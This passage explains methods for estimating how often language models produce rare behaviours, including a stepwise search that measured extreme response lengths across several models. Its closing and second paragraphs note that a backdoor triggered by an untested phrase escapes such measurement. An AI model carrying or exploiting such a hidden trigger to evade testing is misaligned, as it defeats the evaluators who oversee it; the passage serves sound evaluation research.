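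Small probabilities can also add up to a large risk even when no single query is likely to produce the behaviour. If each of 500,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing it, the chance that at least one does is over 99%.

Jones and colleagues can forecast a behaviour only if they can already recognise it in an output, so their method does not cover behaviours that nobody has specified. It also assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. If a model misbehaves only after a trigger phrase that no test query contains, the measured probabilities will not reflect that misbehaviour.

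### Reaching the tail in steps

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, published in September 2026, estimate the probability of extreme behaviour by approaching it in steps. They generate 1,000 random prompts, keep the 100 that produce the most extreme responses, and make small changes to those to get a new set that is at least as extreme. They repeat this until enough responses pass a chosen limit. Each completed step keeps the top tenth, so after k steps the estimated probability is

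0.1ᵏ × (share of the final set that passes the limit)

One test looked for responses of at least 20,000 tokens. For OLMo-3-7B, the longest tenth of the first set of responses had at least 479 tokens, and the longest tenth of the second set had at least 992. In the third set, 38.5% of responses reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.385, or about 0.4%, from 2,800 responses. Random sampling with the same number of prompts would have produced only about 11 such responses. For an event with a probability of one in 100,000, the stepwise method would need about 4,600 responses, while random sampling would need ten million to find 100 cases. Eshra and colleagues checked their estimates against random sampling only for more common events, so the stepwise method's accuracy for events this rare is unproven.

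Eshra and colleagues applied the method to ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. With one shared source of prompts, the probability of a response of at least 20,000 tokens ranged from 0.03% for Claude at high reasoning effort to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning, and was 1.3% for GPT-5.4. The prompts were random strings of 40 tokens, chosen using the embeddings of a small language model. Using a different model for this step changed some estimates by a factor of up to about 100. They therefore say that their figures can be used to compare models, but not to estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

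The method needs a score that rises gradually towards the behaviour, as length does. A backdoor may not have one, because a prompt with half the trigger can produce the same harmless answer as a prompt with none of it. The score then can't guide the search. If nobody has specified the behaviour, there is no score to use.
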